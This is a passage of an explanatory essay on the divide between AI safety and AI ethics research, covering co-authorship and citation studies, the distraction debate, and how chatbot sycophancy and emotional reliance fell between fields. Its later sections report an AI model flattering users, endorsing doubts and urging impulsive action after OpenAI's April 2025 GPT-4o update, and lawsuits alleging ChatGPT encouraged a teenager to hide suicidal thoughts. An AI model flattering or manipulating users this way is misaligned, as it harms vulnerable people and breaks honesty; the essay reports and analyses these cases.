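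The 21.5% is also puzzlingly high. If every author belonged to one of two groups, shuffling the labels should give roughly the average for all pairs, which the table implies is about 18% for groups of similar size. Roytburg and Miller may have left mixed authors out of the two groups when they measured the real network, but included them in the shuffle. Mixed authors tend to have more papers and so more co-authors, which would raise the expected figure. If so, part of the shortfall comes from comparing less connected people with better connected ones, not from whether they work on safety or ethics.

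They also claim that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist however one divided the authors, because in most networks a few people have many of the connections.

Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile, and say that removing the best-connected authors makes it decay much faster than in their simulated networks. Their numbers don't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 points in the simulation with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. The homophily figures are better evidence of fragility. Without the 400 best-connected authors, homophily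 rises to 90.7%, so the share of links that cross between the fields falls by almost half. But 400 people are nearly a tenth of the network, which is more than the "handful" of brokers the abstract describes.

The division between safety and ethics is weaker among papers than among researchers. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily was 71.2%. More than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper, so many people evidently write both kinds.

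Roytburg and Miller also covered only conference papers. They left out journals, company reports and preprints (papers put online before peer review), the last partly to avoid counting the same work twice. These omissions matter more for AI safety than for AI ethics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) complained in *AI safety* that much interesting work in the field appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research. Safety researchers who publish at academic conferences are probably the most likely to meet AI ethicists, so the fields as a whole may be further apart than the conference papers suggest.

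### Whether they read each other

Researchers in two fields can exchange ideas without writing papers together. For example, the doctors who studied Raynaud's syndrome needed to read research on fish oil but didn't need to co-author it. Roytburg and Miller accept this point. They chose to study co-authorship because it shows full engagement with someone's work, while people cite papers for many reasons. They describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation.

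Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring whether researchers in each field read the other's work. For ethics, they used the 1,775 papers published at AIES and FAccT from 2018 to July 2025. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints. They then used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of all but 19 of the papers for any reference to the other field.

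By this count, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Safety papers are more likely to mention AI ethics than ethics papers are to mention AI safety, despite the common complaint that safety researchers ignore ethics. Most of these mentions are brief. The model also scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4% of papers scored low on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement", one of their four modes of engagement.

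They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show that a lack of engagement is deliberate. A paper on an obscure failure in a game-playing robot will score low because AI ethics has nothing to do with its subject. Given how narrow most technical papers are, it is slightly surprising that 40% of safety papers mention AI ethics at all. As with homophily, it would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields mention each other.

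The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons convinced them, so the later figures are not an independent check. They describe checking only the scores, not the simpler judgement behind the 75% and 60%.

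A proper citation study would count how often papers in each field cite papers in the other, and compare that with the number expected from the size of each field. It would also detect safety papers that use a method from a FAccT paper without mentioning AI ethics.

### What each field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classified the risks that each paper deals with and the remedies it proposes. They drew up the categories together and revised them three times, ending with 60 kinds of risk for AI ethics and 56 for AI safety. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. To reduce bias, the papers appeared in random order and the categories were reordered each time. But they acknowledge that nobody repeated the work independently, so the results depend on one person's reading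 of some 3,500 abstracts.

Some risks are studied almost entirely in one field. Ethicists are nearly alone in studying software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, the unequal effects of AI on the environment, automated decisions that people can't challenge, and mismatches between how fair a system is and how fair it seems.

Safety researchers do almost all the work on AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or do something dangerous while exploring. The same is true of work on outsiders who tamper with the reward signal a system learns from, and on "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Safety researchers also study the written reasoning of language models, which may not be the real basis for a model's answer.

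None of this is alarming in itself, because each list roughly fits its field's methods. Researchers use interviews to study how software affects warehouse workers and experiments on models to study reward tampering.

Seven kinds of risk crossed over most often, meaning that papers from one field fitted a category from the other's list. The two fields usually approach them differently:

| Shared risk | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
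|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Missing or useless explanations of automated decisions | How a model's internal workings produce its behaviour |
| Wrong assumptions about what a system should do or can do | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Requirements that fail to capture how a system works or ought to work |
| Poor benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
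| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether a system stays reliable throughout its life |
| Secrecy about training data | Copyright, abusive content and accountability | What a model memorises, and how well it handles new cases |
| Conditions that differ from the training data | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps working |
| Malicious use | Users who bypass safeguards, corrupted training data and unethical commands | Similar attacks, and the misuse of models that anyone can download |

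Work in AI safety and AI ethics can fall under the same category but address different problems. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan needs an explanation she can act on, and a diagram of the model's internal circuits won't help her. The two fields overlap more when conditions change. If a hospital installs a diagnostic system trained on patients elsewhere, the system may become less accurate, and less accurate for some groups than for others. The same test data could reveal both problems.

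The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers may also exaggerate the overlap. They classified ethics papers by venue, so a paper on bypassing a chatbot's safeguards counts as ethics research if AIES published it, even if a safety researcher wrote it. Such a paper would still be evidence of contact between the fields, but it would show a safety researcher publishing at an ethics conference rather than an ethicist taking up a safety problem.

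AI safety and AI ethics overlap mostly on what AI should value, and much less on how to build it. Among the remedies, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the overlap most striking in work on human values, where researchers in both fields try to find out what people want and build it into AI systems. Of the 59 papers that did most to bring the two fields together, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with making systems robust against attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers covered.

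Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the wording of titles and abstracts from the two fields year by year. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they reported that safety papers were growing more like ethics papers, but cautioned that AI-written prose may explain part of the trend. If researchers in both fields use the same few chatbots to polish their abstracts, the abstracts will sound more alike even if the research doesn't change.

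### Harm to society in safety papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model assigned each paper to AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, whereas AI ethicists more often study the people a system affects.

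Silva writes from a critical position, arguing that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people because of the ideas it grew from. The paper states in advance which results would count against its expectations, which makes the numbers more useful to readers who don't share that view. But the gap between 11% and 78% partly reflects how the fields were defined. The language model's instructions described AI ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so the model was likely to classify papers that discuss such harms as AI ethics. A safety researcher may also be trying to prevent harm to society without saying so in the abstract.

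In Silva's count, safety research makes up 3.7% of the papers at the three AI ethics conferences, slightly more than its 3.1% share at the seven machine-learning and language conferences. Those seven published 97.1% of the safety papers and the ethics conferences only 63, but the ethics conferences published just 2.5% of all the papers counted. AI ethics conferences are hardly closed to safety research, although one might expect a larger share at conferences about the harm AI does.

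### Drawing the line, and meeting across it

All these results depend on where the researchers drew the line between the fields, which varied between studies. Roytburg and Miller allowed for mixed papers, while Silva's model assigned each paper one label. Silva put research on explaining ordinary systems in its own category, but Roytburg and Miller counted "explainability" towards safety. In their 2020 count, Juric and colleagues treated AI ethics as a branch of AI safety and filed fairness and privacy under technical safety, which leaves little room to ask how separate the two fields are. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) looked at the views of experts in "AI safety & ethics" as one group, while noting that some scholars are trying to close a gap between the two.

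The two fields now share a sizeable conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). IASEAI covers both fields by design, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a recent attempt to build a community with knowledge of each. The proceedings of its second conference run to more than 660 pages and include the final version of Roytburg and Miller's paper, published in July 2026.

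A joint conference can still keep the two fields apart. Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks. They want it to hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Such reviewers matter because, as the previous section suggests, a researcher who works between two fields needs someone who can judge the whole paper and give credit for it. A fairly easy way to check whether IASEAI is making a difference would be to count how many of its papers have authors from both fields and see whether those people keep working together.

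## Does attention to one field take attention from the other?

The evidence so far suggests that attention to AI safety has not generally taken attention from AI ethics. Warnings about human extinction don't seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does, and several AI ethics organisations received larger grants after those warnings reached the newspapers in 2023. But researchers have mostly measured opinions, web searches and a few grants. They know much less about how lawmakers divide their time or how young researchers choose a field, where competition is more likely.

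### The distraction argument

In 2023, many people argued that concern about existential risk from AI distracted from existing problems. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as quoted by Häggström. She thought people were using the story to hijack attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained that it distracted from tractable problems people could start on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She did support preventing AI systems that kill people, and suggested that governments start by banning lethal autonomous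 weapons.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explain in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how concern about extinction might distract from other harms. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so their attention clusters on the same issues. A politician who hears a list of ten dangers may remember three, which will probably include extinction but may not include biased mortgage software.

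They add that a rule written for one danger can make another harder to address. If governments restrict the open release of AI models, they may keep a dangerous system from spreading but also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. This conflict would exist even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk a global priority, though they don't want research on it to stop. They claim that prioritising existential risk may hurt work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms wouldn't hurt work on existential risk. Limited attention can't explain that asymmetry, because a committee that spends an afternoon on hiring software can't spend the same afternoon on loss of control. They also need to claim that extinction is frightening enough to push out everything else. They concede that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers'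 attention to AI safety in general, which could help the people working on present harms.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, gives different reasons for its position. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither complaint depends on attention being limited. Warnings of extinction could bring more money to every kind of AI research and still leave the companies too powerful, so evidence about crowding out can't settle whether the complaints are justified.

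The argument continued after the events of 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral because hardly anyone disagrees with it, but in practice it directs attention to imagined catastrophes.

### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström describes two neighbouring fields within a wider subject. Here the fields are AI safety and AI ethics, and the wider subject is the study of what AI does to society and how to make it turn out well. If the wider subject gets a fixed amount of attention, any attention AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. But attention to AI safety may also make people more interested in the wider subject, and some of that interest may reach AI ethics. Since AI ethics receives whatever attention doesn't go to AI safety, it gains only if attention to the wider subject grows by more than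 attention to AI safety does.

In this invented example, AI safety always gains 20 units of attention, and only the growth of the total differs.

| | Total | AI safety | AI ethics | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Total stays fixed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Total grows by 10 | 110 | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| Total grows by 30 | 130 | 60 | 70 | 54% |

In the last row, AI ethics gains attention but its share falls. An ethicist who looks at the share of headlines could honestly report that coverage of extinction was crowding out her subject, even though there were more articles about bias than ever. The share matters most where the total can't grow quickly, such as when a committee has one day for AI before a vote.

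Comparing attention before and after an event can also be misleading. Suppose the release of ChatGPT would by itself have raised attention to AI ethics from 60 to 90, but attention rose only to 70 because people were talking about extinction. The distraction argument would then be right even though attention to AI ethics had grown.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

The broadest test of this is a study by Erich Grunewald (2023), which Häggström cites. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked at what happened after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that spring. His evidence included policy, web searches, social media followers and grants. He also considered the comparison with environmentalism, which he found less reassuring than some people do.

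After the burst of coverage, Google searches rose for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias", and most of the ten ethicists and organisations he checked. Well-known ethicists also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

Interest in AI of every kind was rising, so Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally for 14 search topics. For ten of them, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. It was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". His summary mentions only copyright as a possible exception, but his range for "AI ethics", the most relevant topic here, is also entirely below zero, though the effect is small (−0.24 to −0.02 standard deviations).

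Grunewald warns that this is weak evidence, because other things he didn't measure probably affected the searches. His model also leaves out the main way AI safety could help AI ethics, which matters for Häggström's question. It assumes that general interest in AI increases interest in existential risk, and never the reverse. If frightening headlines make people curious about AI, and some of them go on to read about bias, the model counts that benefit as an effect of general interest in AI.

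The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two AI ethics groups. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

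These figures make it unlikely that talk of extinction caused an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics. A slower loss is still possible, since foundations take months to decide on grants and may have made some of these decisions before the spring. The figures also cover only a few well-known organisations, whose founders were in the news. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $1 million in 2021 but isn't listed among DAIR's funders in Grunewald's figures for 2023. Nobody seems to have extended the figures to 2025 or 2026, or compared them with grants to AI safety, so it is unclear whether the two fields' budgets have continued to rise together.

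There are no good figures on hiring either. The rise in safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted need not have taken attention from ethics, since most of the papers at those conferences belonged to neither field. To find out, someone would have to follow individual researchers and see how many of those in safety would otherwise have worked on ethics. Many might have gone into ordinary machine learning instead.

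### Experiments on public concern

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides which participants hear about extinction. Häggström cites an early one by Friedrich (2023), with 82 participants. Those who thought about AI safety first were no less concerned about biased AI afterwards, and they were more willing to support policies against it. Thinking about bias first didn't reduce concern about safety either. These results are only suggestive because the sample was so small.

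Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result later. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

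Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

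The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The rise in the third experiment was smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

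One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the third had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one of each kind. Still, Hoes and Gilardi are right that the evidence for distraction is inconsistent.

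The evidence that warnings of extinction help AI ethics is inconsistent too. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post about the paper, calls the finding "rather definitive" and claims that information about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms, but the increase was clear only in the first experiment. In an announcement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

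The experiments also have a limit that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Hoes and Gilardi's main results are about how much each danger concerns people, not which dangers they put first, which is what the distraction argument is about. Someone who rates dangers one at a time can give all of them ten out of ten, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but only about half a percent tell Gallup that AI or computer technology is the country's most important problem.

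The experiments also don't show what happens after months of coverage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while people become more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction may do AI ethics little lasting good or harm, and safety campaigners would have a selfish reason to talk about nearer problems.

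### Lawmakers and the news

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes his response to Hoes and Gilardi, in which he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and he didn't think the second kind had happened either. Since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, he had seen many cases in which the safety and ethics coalitions benefited from each other, although they generally didn't want to work together.

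The order is a good example, since it came months after the warnings of extinction and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Similarly, a group of members of the European Parliament were sceptical of the pause letter's claims about existential risk, but answered it with a letter of their own pressing for action on AI.

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after Biden's order, is better evidence for the distraction argument. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. Grunewald found this partly convincing, because an international meeting has good reason to concentrate on international dangers, but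 he still counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so it resembles the case in the second row of the table above.

News coverage in 2026 suggests a different kind of distraction. The attack on Hugging Face that summer got a few headlines. Coxon's resignation in September, with its warnings about people's lives, seems to have got far more. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that warnings from Anthropic employees had created a "tsunami of media attention". The difference is easy to explain, since hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas anyone can understand the idea that AI might kill them.

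However, both stories were about AI safety, so the comparison doesn't show that safety took attention from ethics. It suggests that reporters prefer predictions of extinction to documented failures, which is a problem for safety researchers who study those failures. It also doesn't show that one story displaced the other. The attack came about two months earlier and alarmed many safety researchers, which probably made them more willing to speak to reporters when Coxon resigned. If so, the attack helped the resignation become the bigger story.

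### When worries compete

Scott Alexander considered this question in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The economist Daron Acemoglu had told newspaper readers to look at AI's present harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander borrowed a distinction from economics. Two worries are complements if worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other, and substitutes if it makes them worry less.

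Alexander noticed that people rarely talk about worries outside AI as substitutes for each other. Nobody tells campaigners to worry about police who fake evidence instead of police brutality, presumably because people who learn of one abuse find it easier to believe in the other. Nobody asks the public to think about COVID variants in poor countries instead of obstruction in Congress either, because those subjects are too far apart to compete noticeably. Alexander thought it would be odd if present and future risks from AI were the only worries that substituted for each other.

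He exaggerates how unusual the argument is. In early 2020 some people said that everyone should worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus, and charities often ask donors to help people abroad because the money goes further there. People may also avoid such comparisons out of politeness, even when two causes do compete.

Alexander's point about money is better. People who paid for work on long-term AI risk, such as donors to the Long-Term Future Fund, did so because they cared about existential risk. If an AI ethicist had persuaded them that superintelligence was a fantasy, they would probably have spent the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, not on algorithmic bias. But this applies only to money tied to its donors' priorities. Governments now fund some AI safety research, and they could have spent that money on AI ethics. The two fields can also compete for legislative time,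 university places and students who could go into either field.

### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström's claim that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists is only partly right. Most of the published calls do seem to be aimed at AI safety, but many of the people making them aren't ethicists. In June 2023 a group of machine-learning researchers made a similar appeal in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*. They included Richards, who studies neuroscience and computing, and Agüera y Arcas, an executive at Google. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend so much time debating extinction. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, worried that speculation would crowd out nearer challenges. Meta was building the technology under discussion and had its own reasons to prefer one kind of regulation to another. These calls are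 more accurately described as coming from people who doubt existential risk, only some of whom are AI ethicists.

Some people in AI safety also complain about AI ethics. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues, despite its title, that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential risk, because the word "safety" has become toxic to the Trump administration and many people in Congress. This is the distraction argument in reverse, and it rests on the author's impressions of Washington. A commenter on the post adds that Yudkowsky has complained about small modern issues derailing the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. But other safety researchers have publicly argued for more attention to ethics. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, for example, Brauner and Chan (2023) want people to talk about present harms as well.

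Nobody has counted these calls systematically. Even if most of them come from one side, that side isn't necessarily less tolerant. Existential risk was getting the headlines in 2023, and people whose subject is already getting attention have little reason to ask others to be quiet.

### How large the risks are

After collecting this evidence, Grunewald concluded that the question wasn't very important. He thinks the underlying disagreement is about how likely and how large the risks are, and that the argument over distraction would disappear if the two sides agreed on that. If existential risk from AI is negligible, it deserves no place in policy even if it distracts from nothing, but if there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, preventing that is worth some loss of attention to other problems.

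He is right that a government can't use evidence about attention to decide which danger matters more. But people who agree about the risks can still disagree about whether attention to one takes attention from the other. A foundation that wants to reduce both kinds of harm needs to know whether a campaign about one will help or hinder work on the other, and lawmakers have to set their agendas long before anyone settles how likely extinction is. It would help to count the hours that legislative committees spent on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and to record which bills they dropped to make room.

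## Which AI problems have fallen between fields?

Researchers can neglect a problem because nobody considers it part of their field. They can also miss one when specialists in several fields each understand one part but nobody puts the parts together, as happened with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

The best-documented AI example of knowledge scattered across fields is the harm chatbots can do to people in mental distress. Another is that AI safeguards work less well in some languages than in English. Institutions can also leave problems uncovered by narrowing their scope, as the British and American AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report have all done since 2025.

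### Chatbots and people in distress

By early 2025, three groups of people each knew something about how a chatbot might harm a vulnerable user.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of truth or the user's interest. AI safety researchers knew about it and treated it as a fault in training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. They traced part of it to the human ratings companies use to train chatbots, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

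Researchers in AI ethics and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) knew about emotional reliance on chatbots. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues read posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2022 that some had become emotionally dependent on it. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may use it more.

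Clinicians watch how a patient at risk of suicide changes over weeks, ask directly about plans, and try to involve family or friends. But they had little reason to read machine-learning papers about how companies score a chatbot's answers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide the problems the same way, listing sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance as an ethics risk. Together, the three groups knew enough to predict that a chatbot that had learned to please people would tend to agree with someone's worst thoughts, that the people who relied on it most would hear this most often, and that nobody else would be present to notice.

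### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how an update made a model more sycophantic. In the relevant stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model learns to produce more answers like those with high scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting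 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter though nobody wanted it to.

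None of OpenAI's checks stopped the launch. The model did well on automated tests of maths, coding and conversation, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included some questions about suicide and health. In a small trial, users liked the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of these testers still felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

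OpenAI also had people studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company employed people who understood sycophancy too, and its published guidelines for the model already discouraged it, but the company lacked a test that could stop a launch.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also admitted that it hadn't focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, because this had been less common a year earlier.

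### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed to his death, and the complaint concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o. His parents allege that the chatbot made their son psychologically dependent on it, encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, and gave him information about methods (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

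The parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A clinician would look for this kind of change, but a filter that scores each message separately can't detect it. The parents also claim that OpenAI tested its models almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed GPT-4o for long conversations.

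OpenAI partly conceded the point about long conversations in *Helping people when they need it most*, which describes work to keep its safeguards reliable in long chats and to recognise a user who had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier chat. But the company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that Adam broke the terms of service, that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

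### What OpenAI measured and changed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In September it announced that it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise the company.

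OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users were in difficulty. OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 against the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject. The last three columns below show whether OpenAI already tested for the subject as standard, and how often each version behaved as OpenAI wanted.

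| Subject | Users showing possible signs each week | Standard test before October 2025? | August GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | No | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | No | 50% | 97% |

The August model did best on the one subject that OpenAI had long tested for. This is consistent with companies fixing what they measure, but the evidence is weak because the three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard. OpenAI also wrote the tests, chose the standard and scored the results with software. When clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, a real improvement but smaller than the software scores showed. The clinicians agreed with each other about 71% to 77% of the time.

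OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that month, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The same person may appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI also warned that rare conditions are hard to count. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people in a million are in danger, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag about 1,900 people, and more than half will be false alarms.

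About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who do. The figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, but they do show that it was a mistake to treat these users as an unusual case.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. The work brought the three kinds of knowledge together about six months after the April update.

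### Lawsuits in 2026

Families have since sued over deaths that occurred after OpenAI added the new tests. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT had reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over the previous three months. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

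If these allegations are true, the new tests did not prevent a serious failure. The allegations can't show how often such failures happen. Each week, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a system that failed one in a thousand of them would fail 1,200 people.

Some of what clinicians know was slow to reach ChatGPT. In May 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel's report *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*. But some such features work only for adults who have agreed beforehand.

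Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. A federal judge had also let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge ruled only that the suit could run alongside a similar case in a state court, and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

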